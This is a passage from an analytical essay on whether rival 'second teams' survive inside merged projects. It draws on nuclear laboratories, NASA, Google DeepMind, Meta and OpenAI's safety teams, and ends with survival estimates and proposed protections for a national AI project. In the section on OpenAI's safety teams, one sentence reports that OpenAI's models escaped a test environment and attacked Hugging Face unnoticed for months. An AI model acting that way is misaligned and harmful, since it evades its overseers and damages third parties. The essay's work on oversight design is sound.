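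The laboratories competed directly again in the 2000s, when the government asked each to design a new warhead that it could trust without a nuclear test. Livermore had started out by taking bigger risks than Los Alamos, but this time it was the cautious choice. It won in 2007, largely because its proposal was closer to a design that had already been tested. World Politics Review's *Administration Moves Forward With Controversial New Nuclear Warhead* reported that Livermore would lead the work and add the best features of the losing design. Los Alamos would then have been a less independent reviewer, because the warhead would have included some of its own work. Congress then refused to fund the warhead.

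The National Academies' 2015 study *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* found that the laboratories reviewed each other's work reasonably well but that competition to design weapons had largely disappeared. It recommended a series of contests to design, build and test prototypes without nuclear explosions, on the clear understanding that none would enter the stockpile. The contests were partly meant to give designers practice in the full range of their work. A reviewer who has never taken a design from an idea to a working object may miss problems that an experienced designer would recognise.

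Each laboratory now looks after its own set of warheads, though officials have sometimes moved work between them, as when they gave Livermore responsibility for the W80, a cruise missile warhead designed at Los Alamos. Most weapons therefore have one responsible laboratory and another that can question its conclusions. Livermore has fully survived as an institution, with its own leadership, designers and budget, but only partly as a parallel team, because the two laboratories seldom develop competing versions of the same weapon.

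The cost of having a second laboratory is hard to separate from the cost of the work it does. Livermore now spends roughly $3 billion a year, but that includes research unrelated to weapons and the care of warheads that someone would have to maintain anyway. Closing it would also mean moving or abandoning large facilities, such as the National Ignition Facility, a laser that cost about $3.5 billion to build. Closing Livermore would therefore save much less than its whole budget. If Bradbury was right that competition encouraged the armed forces to order weapons they did not need, the rivalry also added costs during the Cold War that did not appear in either laboratory's accounts.

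## What AI companies have done with rival teams

AI companies resemble a merged AI project more closely than NASA or a weapons laboratory does. Each has a chief executive who can move chips from one team to another, and they are racing one another with less computing power than they want. But they rarely set up rival teams on purpose. Google and Meta ended up with several groups building similar models mostly through acquisitions and growth.

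OpenAI's best-known cases involve *checkers*, teams that study the dangers of a system someone else is building and have no system of their own to finish. A *builder* trains its own system, so it can be a parallel team in the first section's sense. The five outcomes fit checkers only loosely, and checkers and builders lose their resources for partly different reasons.

### Google's two laboratories

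When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, it already had its own laboratory in California, Google Brain. Jeff Dean, who helped found Brain, described on the podcast Latent Space how their work overlapped. Brain was building language models, other groups in Brain and Google Research were building models that also handled images, and DeepMind had its own versions of both, called Chinchilla and Flamingo.

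The overlap exposed at least one expensive mistake. In March 2022 DeepMind's researchers reported that most large language models were too big for the amount of text they had learned from. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and about 20 word fragments of training text for each. It beat an older DeepMind model four times its size that had used the same computing power. Brain's biggest model, PaLM, came out a month later with 540 billion parameters and fewer than 1.5 word fragments for each. Its test scores were excellent, so Google's managers could not have spotted the waste from them. Brain made the next version smaller and trained it on more text. The mistake affected efficiency rather than safety, but a second team had found it in a system that appeared to work.

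Dean saw mostly drawbacks to having several teams. One of his interviewers told him that a former OpenAI executive who later worked at Google had contrasted OpenAI, which would bet everything on one project, with Google, where everyone had a quota of computing power. Dean partly agreed. He had written a short memo calling it stupid to split chips and the best people among separate efforts. In it he proposed a single model that could handle text, images and other data from the start, and that model became Gemini.

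OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Google declared a "code red". On April 20, 2023, Google merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, called the merger Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. Google's stated reasons were mainly about speed. In *Google DeepMind* (Pichai and Hassabis), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected faster progress from "one focused team" backed by Google's computing resources. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) added that the company needed to simplify how it made decisions. Both men also promised responsible development, but neither explained why one team would be more careful than two.

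Neither of Google's two laboratories was clearly ahead of the other, and both seemed to be behind OpenAI. Google pooled them to catch up, and both teams gave up their separate projects. In most of the earlier cases, by contrast, a second team lost its money or people to a more successful team in the same organization.

Gemini's leaders still defended the merger three years later, in a conversation The Transcript Desk published as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a long-serving DeepMind researcher, said that AI research had once been more like academic exploration, but each large model had become a major operation. Noam Shazeer preferred one unified team to five small ones. They were judging their own project, but they also knew better than most people what the separate teams had lacked.

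Google briefly kept using Brain's PaLM models after Brain stopped being a separate team. It launched PaLM 2 in May 2023 and the first Gemini models that December. On August 15, 2024, Google shut down the PaLM API, which most outside developers had used to access PaLM, and told them to switch to Gemini. DeepMind's Chinchilla and Flamingo had only ever been research models. By the tests in the first section, the two teams combined.

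Google also consolidated most of its computing power for training. In April 2024 it moved the remaining model-building teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai described this as "concentrating compute-intensive model building in one place". BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the move put the expensive computing power needed for training under one arm of the company. Google Research kept other fields, such as quantum computing and algorithms, but could no longer train a rival to Gemini.

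Pooling seemed to work for a while. In November 2025 Gemini 3 overtook its competitors, but Google soon fell behind again, and by August 2026 its next flagship model had missed three release dates. Engineers told Nolan (2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*) that Google had concentrated on search and chat in 2025 and neglected coding. Two people familiar with the work blamed limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, according to a Reuters report in CTech, *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini*.

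A second team with its own chips might have focused on coding and given Google a fallback. It would also have left fewer chips for Gemini, and a shortage of chips was part of the problem. The merger had not ended the arguments over resources. People who might once have led separate models now argued about what a single model should be good at.

Google responded by concentrating authority further. On August 5, 2026, Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis in running Google DeepMind day to day, and Dean and another of Gemini's original leaders, Oriol Vinyals, left. An engineer told Nolan that Google's usual remedy for a failing project was a huge reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute". CTech reported that some of the departing leaders had run teams that were unusually free to do research unrelated to training Gemini, and that Google had not yet said what would happen to those teams.

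That month the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that it no longer considered DeepMind a frontier laboratory, citing departures and poor allocation of computing power. That judgement now looks wrong, since Google has since released Gemini 4, one of the strongest publicly available models. The reorganisation may have helped, but Google was already working on the model when it happened.

### Meta's replacement team

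Meta built a new team to replace one that had disappointed it. Its Llama 4 models had a poor reception in April 2025. In June it agreed to invest about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In August Wang divided this into four groups and assigned one of them, TBD Lab, to train the largest models. He dissolved the group responsible for Llama about seven weeks after Meta had announced the new organisation, and spread its staff among research, products and infrastructure.

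Meta's older research laboratory, FAIR, took a more distinctive approach. Its founder, Yann LeCun, argued that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence and worked instead on *world models*, which learn from video and other data to predict how a physical scene will change. Under Wang's plan, FAIR would supply ideas for TBD Lab's training runs. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and the product and infrastructure groups, but spared TBD Lab. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company and continue his research there. FAIR could still do research, but it had no prospect of training a full-scale rival to TBD Lab's models, so it was at best a backup.

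Meta spent about $70 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, so a lack of money cannot explain these cuts. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. If he meant it, the shortage was partly of leaders' time, which a bigger budget cannot easily increase.

By August 2026 Meta was ahead of Google on a model performance index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, whose co-founder spoke to Nolan. Meta's recovery makes closing the Llama group easier to defend, but it is weak evidence against LeCun's approach, which Meta never tried at the same scale.

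### OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It made this internal checker an unusually specific promise of 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher, led the team.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who said the superalignment team never got close to the promised amount. OpenAI reassessed each team's computing budget every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but senior managers routinely turned down the superalignment team's requests. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious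 ideas. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promised 20% meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three. The New Yorker's figure may be a share of a larger total, so comparing it with 20% could exaggerate the shortfall. Even so, all of Kahn's sources agreed that the team received far less than 20% of the 2023 amount.

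Superalignment also lost Sutskever's protection. In November 2023 Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was soon back, and Sutskever never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that getting chips became harder after that, and they thought Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to get more. Another source said the team had struggled from the beginning. Sutskever could protect the team only while he kept his standing inside the company, whereas Congress could defend the second F-35 engine against the Pentagon because the Pentagon could not remove Congress.

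In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the ten-month-old team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company said it had moved them into its broader research organisation. Of the five outcomes, this is closest to combining with the front-runner.

OpenAI also disbanded its AGI readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Early in 2026 it disbanded its seven-person mission alignment team, created in September 2024 to promote the company's aim of benefiting humanity, and moved the staff to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In July 2026 the company put its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety, and the head of safety systems left, according to The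 Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The head of ethics and the chief futurist had left by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. A spokesperson denied to The Next Web that the company had disbanded the team (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). In both accounts, senior staff in different teams are responsible for particular risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The spokesperson said that they all reported to the head of safety.

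Spreading the work out has advantages. A central safety team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, whereas a specialist who works with the engineers may see a problem sooner. Having a separate team did not guarantee safety either. While the preparedness team still existed, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and nobody noticed for months. In early August, after the reported break-up, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached the company's own critical threshold, so some kind of check was evidently still working. But OpenAI has not said who made that decision, so it is hard to credit the new arrangement.

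Google made a similar change in April 2024, when it moved its responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind to put them closer to the people building the models. This probably gives checkers better access, but the person who wants to release the model may then control their budget and promotions.

A shortage of chips explains the treatment of builders better than the treatment of checkers. Google had limited chips, which fits the hypothesis that races end second teams when money cannot quickly buy more of a scarce input. Among the checkers, Superalignment also needed a lot of computing power, but a seven-person team that promoted the company's mission presumably needed very little, and that team closed too. Checkers depend more on a senior person wanting to hear from them than on the supply of chips.

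Checkers also have less to fall back on when they lose that support, because a checker who leaves may still do useful work but be unable to check the system that caused the worry. LeCun could take his ideas elsewhere and raise money to build a system with them. Leike continued his research at Anthropic, but he could no longer examine OpenAI's unreleased models.

### Companies that pay for two lines of models

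Some companies fund two lines of models at once, usually when another company owns one of them. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and in August 2025 it released a large language model it had trained itself. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic while developing its own Nova models. Google owns part of Anthropic and rents it chips, even though Anthropic's Claude competes with Google's Gemini.

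These arrangements are good evidence that large companies see value in a hedge, but poor evidence that a second team can last inside a single project. Amazon's chief executive cannot close Anthropic or move its engineers to Nova. Each partner has its own managers, other investors and paying customers. The in-house team is often the second team in these pairs, and it is useful even when its model is behind, because a company with no model of its own would have little bargaining power over its partner.

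Customers can also keep a rival supplied with chips. Google Cloud rents the company's AI chips to outside developers, which leaves fewer for Gemini, and its executives hoped that Kavukcuoglu's appointment would ease their disputes with DeepMind over the limited supply, according to CTech. Anthropic pays for its chips, so cutting it off would cost Google revenue. Livermore had similar protection because the Army wanted its nuclear shells.

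When Dean left Google in August 2026, he and a colleague, Sanjay Ghemawat, started a company to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Google became a founding investor and will supply the company with cloud computing. They did not describe the company as a rival to Gemini, so it is at most a partial counterexample.

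Inside a single company, a second approach is more likely to survive as a small experiment. In May 2025, Google DeepMind demonstrated Gemini Diffusion, which generates a whole passage of text by refining random noise, whereas ordinary language models produce text one word fragment at a time. Google presented it as an experiment, and it was not a full-scale alternative to the main Gemini models.

### How quickly the teams ended

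For builders, the times below start when a front-runner appeared, or when the organisation Meta chose to replace its existing effort appeared, and end at the decision about the second team. For checkers, they start when the team was created, because OpenAI's main models were already the front-runner.

| Team | Job | Outcome | Time to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain and DeepMind | Building | Combined | Less than 5 months after ChatGPT |
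| Meta's Llama group | Building | Closed | About 7 weeks |
| FAIR at Meta | Research and building | Shrank to a backup | Less than 4 months |
| OpenAI superalignment | Checking | Combined | 10 months |
| OpenAI mission alignment | Promoting the mission | Closed | About 16 months |
| OpenAI preparedness | Checking | Disputed | About 33 months |

These times probably make second teams look more fragile than they are. Reporters write about reorganisations, and few would notice a small team that kept its funding. A company could also be training a second system in secret. Much of the evidence about computing power comes from anonymous employees, some of whom had lost the argument over it, and companies wrote their announcements partly to reassure staff and investors.

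A government might also keep a team that a company would cut. When Google merged its laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic were still developing their own models, so other systems would be available if Gemini failed. The same failure would be much worse for a government that had put all its developers into one project. The government would also have to deal with any harm to the public from a hidden fault, whereas a company might never have to pay for much of that harm.

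## How long rival teams would last in a merged AI project

A government that ran its country's only frontier AI project would have more reason than Google or Meta to keep a second team. But few published designs for such a project provide for one, and those that encourage several approaches usually let the leaders drop those approaches.

### What designers have proposed

In a 2024 note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively argued against centralising. They had not seen a plan with checks nearly strong enough to restrain a single project once it became powerful. One of their ideas was to limit the project to safety testing and *pre-training*, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Several private companies would then adapt and sell its models. The companies would compete for customers, but all their products would come from the same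 base model, so a hidden fault in it could reach all of them. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), a plan for countries other than the United States and China, also suggests pooling pre-training, which has the same drawback.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a self-described work in progress, tentatively prefers a project run by a coalition of democratic countries to the other feasible options. It models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran an early network of communications satellites. The new organisation would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, so it could have two rival contractors, but the design does not require a second.

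Under the proposed voting rules, a second laboratory might be easier to drop than to hire. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, including which laboratory to hire, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founding countries. The draft treaty does not list ending a contract as a major decision, so unless that changed, the United States could dismiss a second laboratory alone, even though it would need other founders' consent to hire one. If dismissal were added to the list, any four founders could block a dismissal.

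Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a project under the direct control of the US government. She recommends a separate team for each line of safety research, because nobody knows which will work. The teams would meet regularly and could merge if one direction looked especially promising. This is sensible advice for research, but it means the plan itself allows the number of teams to shrink. Even with separate safety teams, the project might train only one large system.

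A European plan comes closer to guaranteeing resources for less favoured work. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose a public institution that would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years and back several different approaches. They would accept a success rate of about 10% if the successes were big enough. They also want at least a quarter of both computing power and staff spending to go to foundational research, because they expect resources would otherwise shift towards work with quick results. But this share is reserved for a type of work, so a director could give all of it to one team.

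Several American proposals take the wartime bomb project as their model. The *AGI Memo* (2025) from SCSP, a Washington think tank, calls for "moonshot" programmes along those lines. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) uses interviews with more than 100 specialists to examine how the country could set up and secure a national project. The bomb project started with four methods and dropped one within six months, and a faithful copy would do the same.

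Other designers avoid a single authority. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, proposed a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies, which would develop AI to defend people against dangerous AI. If one laboratory lost control of a system, the others would have similarly strong systems to oppose it. Bengio wanted the laboratories to be independent because a strong authority over all of them could fail. But he also suggested an umbrella organisation that might pool their computing power, and if it held most of the chips, it would have a director's power. The Oxford researcher Joshua Tan received a $15,000 grant to work on setting up such a network and on the incentive problems he saw in Bengio's version, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Practical Bengio* (2024). A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) would also keep several companies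 in several countries, with the United States and China agreeing to a slowdown that each could verify.

A single project could also emerge without a merger. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that OpenAI's chief executive told employees about three possibilities the industry had discussed. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs" (AI chips). That firm would not inherit a rival team, so it would have to create one.

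### The record of 17 second teams

Earlier second teams offer a rough starting point for a forecast. The table below includes a team if it meets three conditions:

- One authority was its main source of money or customers.
- It pursued the same goal as another team at the same time, by a different route.
- It had, or was competing for, enough resources to finish a complete system of its own.

This section adds three cases. In 1955 the US Air Force started Titan, a second long-range missile from a different company, in case its first, Atlas, failed. Both went into service, Atlas in 1959 and Titan in 1962. The Soviet Union opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory in 1955, nine years after its first, and both still exist. The US Navy gave its first two nuclear submarines different reactors, one cooled by water (Nautilus) and the other by liquid sodium (Seawolf). The sodium system leaked, and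 the Navy replaced it with a water-cooled reactor after less than two years in service.

| Second team | Main pressure | Scarce input | Outside sponsor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas centrifuge, 1942 | Front-runners, race | Workers, materials | None | Closed |
| Gaseous diffusion, 1943 | Deadline | Time | None | Shrank to a backup |
| Implosion bomb, 1943–44 | Race | Physicists, machine shop | None | Continued in full |
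| Electromagnetic separation, 1946 | Front-runner | Money | None | Closed |
| Livermore, from 1952 | Front-runner | Test slots | Armed forces, Congress | Continued in full |
| Second Soviet laboratory, from 1955 | Race | Unclear | None known | Continued in full |
| Titan missile, from 1955 | Budget, race | Money | None clear | Continued in full |
| Seawolf's sodium reactor, 1950s | Front-runner | Engineers | None | Closed |
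| General Electric's fighter engine, from 1984 | Budget | Money | None | Continued in full |
| Advanced centrifuge, 1985 | Budget | Money | None effective | Closed |
| F-35's second engine, 2011 | Budget | Money | Congress, until 2011 | Closed |
| SpaceX's crew capsule, from 2014 | Budget | Money | None | Continued in full |
| Sierra Nevada's crew capsule, 2014 | Budget | Money | None | Closed |
| Blue Origin's lunar lander, from 2021 | Budget | Money | Some in Congress | Continued in full, after two years as a backup |
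| Dynetics' lunar lander, 2021–23 | Budget | Money | Some in Congress | Closed |
| Google Brain and DeepMind, 2023 | Race | Chips | None | Combined |
| Meta's Llama group, 2025 | Race | Leaders' time | None | Closed |

Seven of the 17 teams (41%) continued in full. Eight closed, one shrank to a backup and one combined with its rival. Some entries are debatable. The two AI cases barely qualify because their teams built fairly similar models. Blue Origin would have counted as a backup in 2022.

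The third condition leaves out four smaller efforts: the isotron, the ionic centrifuge, the Camel programme and Meta's FAIR laboratory. None ended with enough resources to finish, so including them would lower the survival rate to a third. The count also excludes OpenAI's safety teams, because they were not building their own system, and the vaccine makers, because they had other customers.

Famous cases are also a biased sample. Historians write about laboratories that last, and auditors investigate cancellations that anger Congress. Small teams leave little trace, whether a manager quietly broke them up or they kept their funding. More of them were probably broken up, which would make the true survival rate lower than 41%. Four of the teams come from the wartime bomb project and four from NASA, so the table also has fewer than 17 independent cases.

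The count is weak evidence about what keeps a team alive. Two of the four teams with an outside sponsor survived, compared with five of the other 13, and one more closure among the sponsored teams would have erased the difference. Four of the nine teams that were mainly short of money survived, as did three of the other eight. The history of the F-35's second engine is better evidence that sponsors help. Most of the survivors without a sponsor had a director who wanted to keep them.

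A clearer pattern is that second teams seem to face most of their danger early, and one that gets through it may last a very long time. Of the ten teams that didn't survive, five lost their place within a year of winning approval or of a rival pulling ahead. At least seven lost it before the favoured system went into use, so they couldn't check the finished product. Both of the second weapons laboratories, by contrast, have lasted more than 70 years.

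### A survival estimate

Let *h* be the chance that a second team loses its place in a given year, through any outcome other than continuing in full. If *h* stays the same, the chance that the team survives for *t* years is

(1 − *h*)^*t*.

Here are three illustrations:

| Illustration | *h* | Survives 1 year | Survives 3 years | Survives 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No clear front-runner | 0.15 | 85% | 61% | 44% |
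| 2. A clear front-runner | 0.40 | 60% | 22% | 8% |
| 3. A clear front-runner, but the second team has an outside sponsor and a guaranteed share of computing power | 0.20 | 80% | 51% | 33% |

All three values of *h* are judgements. If the 41% in the historical record had been a three-year survival rate, it would imply an *h* of about 0.26. Illustration 1 uses a lower value because directors have less reason to choose between routes when none is ahead, as in the spring of 1942. Illustration 2 uses a higher value because chips are easy to reassign and both AI companies in the table ended a team within months. Illustration 3 assumes that protection halves the risk, and this assumption has the least evidence.

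The chance of surviving three years depends heavily on the value chosen for *h*. With a clear front-runner, it is 42% if *h* is 0.25 and only 6% if *h* is 0.6. For a protected team, it is 73% if *h* is 0.1 and 27% if *h* is 0.35. A team protected only on paper would still belong in illustration 2.

A merged project would probably begin without a clear front-runner and acquire one as results came in. If that takes a year, an unprotected second team has a 15% chance of being shut down in the first year and a 40% chance in each of the next two, so its chance of surviving all three is 31%. With a sponsor and guaranteed computing power from the second year, that chance rises to 54%. The central forecast is therefore that an unprotected second team would probably not last three years, while a well-protected one would have roughly even odds.

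Uncertainty about *h* makes long survival somewhat more likely than these figures suggest. If *h* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, its average is 0.4, but the chance of surviving three years is 29%, compared with 22% if *h* were known to be 0.4. Most of that 29% comes from the case where *h* is 0.2. Surviving the first two years is therefore evidence that a team will also survive the third.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

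When Groves shut a plant, its workers left and its machines were hard to restart. A director can store and copy an AI model at almost no cost, so one who closes Team B could keep its latest model and resume from there if Team A failed. The stored model might even be useful for checking Team A's answers. But it would fall behind quickly, and the people who understood it would take other jobs. Cheap storage also makes closure feel less final, which may make a director quicker to choose it.

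AI systems now do much of the work of AI research, so a second team could need fewer people, and losing some of its engineers to Team A would matter less. But it would need chips even more, and a director can reassign chips faster than Oppenheimer could move physicists. If both teams used the same model as a research assistant, they might also pick up the same mistakes. Keeping their approaches independent would then require separate research tools, and Team B's might be worse.

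AI development is also faster than development in any of the historical cases, so a calendar year may be the wrong unit. A yearly *h* of 0.4 equals about a 12% chance of being cut at each quarterly review. If faster progress led to eight reviews a year with the same risk at each, three-year survival would fall from 22% to 5%. Survival estimates based on the historical average for aircraft engines and spacecraft could therefore be much too high.

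A lead may also compound. If Team A's model speeds up Team A's research, a gap of a few months can widen even when both teams have the same number of chips. Forethought worries about this happening between separate companies. It suggests, among other remedies, making the leader sell rivals the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of systems trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best. A similar rule inside a merged project would keep Team B close to the front, but Team B would be tempted to build on those weights and could inherit their faults.

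Some critics reject the comparison with the Manhattan Project, which officials use freely. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She cites experts who point out that AI capabilities, unlike nuclear weapons, can be released to the public for almost anyone to use and improve. A writer for Lawfare adds that leadership in AI means leading in many uses, whereas the bomb project had only one, and that secret, centralised development would concentrate power and undermine public trust.

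These objections are good reasons not to copy the bomb project, but they weaken the forecast less. Eight of the 17 teams worked on nuclear weapons, nuclear fuel or reactors. Three of those eight survived, as did four of the other nine. Dropping every nuclear case would raise the survival rate only from 41% to 44%.

The difference in goals matters more, and it could help or hurt a second team. The bomb project had a measurable product and a clear end point. In an AI project, everyone might never agree that the job was done, so Team B would never become entirely unnecessary. AI also has many uses, so Team B might find its own customer, as Livermore did. But a director could instead assign different uses to each team, and teams that never attempt the same task can't check each other's work well.

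Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is useful as a warning against giving one person enormous responsibility. This warning applies especially to a merged project, where the official who decides whether to release Team A's system might also decide whether Team B exists.

### Protections that might work

A separate budget is the most familiar protection. If a legislature sets aside money for Team B, the director cannot use it to cover Team A's overruns. But legislatures usually approve funding one year at a time, and money is of little use to Team B if the director controls all the chips.

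Reserved computing power deals with that problem more directly, but the wording of the promise matters, as OpenAI's superalignment team found. A strong promise would give Team B a fixed percentage of all the project's chips, including new ones, and have an outsider measure its share every month. The percentage must also be large enough. In the first section's example, Team B needs 30% of the chips for a year to finish a system, so even if it got all of the 25% that Petropoulos and colleagues reserve for foundational research, that would only keep it going as a backup.

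Giving Team B 30% of the chips would also cost less than an equal split. Team A would finish about two and a half months later than if it had all the chips, instead of six months later. At $200 million a month, keeping Team B would cost about $0.5 billion instead of $1.2 billion. If the other numbers in the keep-or-cut rule stay the same, Team B is worth keeping as a hedge until Team A's chance of success reaches about 91%, compared with 80% under an equal split. This assumes that Team B's chance of success does not depend on how quickly it works.

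Putting Team B's chips abroad could make the promise harder to break. In Forethought's international design, half the project's computing power would be outside the United States. If Team B's chips were in that half, under another government's control, a director in Washington could not simply reassign them. But a diplomatic quarrel could then cut off Team B.

A required second opinion would protect Team B near the end, when it has little value left as a hedge. American law already requires one for nuclear weapons. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of their permissions. She would add separate audit and risk-monitoring teams, and a channel for dissent that has to resolve complaints, not just record them. Such a board could refuse to consider a release until it had Team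 B's written assessment.

That rule would protect a second builder only if it required the reviewers to have trained a comparable system of their own. Otherwise the director could close Team B and still comply by hiring a few good auditors. The rule probably shouldn't give Team B a veto, because Team B would gain from delaying its rival. A fixed deadline for the assessment would limit the delay, and publishing Team B's past warnings would show whether it tended to exaggerate.

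Having time to spare also helps. One plan in the AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* has the United States build a lead of at least a year over its rivals and then use that time to make AI safe. A project with a year's lead would lose much less by waiting for Team B's assessment. But the pressure to give Team A every chip would be strongest while the project was still building that lead.

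Any guarantee still needs an end date. Petropoulos and colleagues note that agencies modelled on ARPA, an American funder of high-risk research, limit projects to five to seven years, which is a long time in AI. It would be better to guarantee Team B two or three full-scale training runs than a number of years. The length of the guarantee would then depend on the pace of development, and the director could not meet it just by paying salaries.

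### Early signs of a cut

Most second teams weaken before they close. Outsiders who could see the project's accounts and computing records might notice some of these signs:

| Sign | Earlier example |
|---|---|
| The leaders stop requesting money for Team B | The Pentagon did this four budgets before Congress stopped funding the F-35's second engine |
| Managers keep refusing Team B's requests for extra chips | OpenAI's superalignment team |
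| Other work pushes Team B out of the queue for large computing runs | Los Alamos's hydrogen bomb group in 1948 |
| Team B starts supplying part of Team A's system instead of building a complete one | The gaseous diffusion plant in 1943 |
| The leaders begin to praise focus and faster decisions | Google before and during its 2023 merger |
| Team B trains on Team A's outputs or starts from its model | None among the 17 teams |

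The last sign is the easiest to miss, because Team B's results would improve. To catch it, an auditor would need to know where Team B's data and starting weights came from. The other signs can have innocent explanations, since every team is sometimes refused chips. A more reliable test is to ask when Team B's next full-scale training run will happen and whether that date has moved since the previous review. If nobody can give a date, Team B is probably already becoming a backup.
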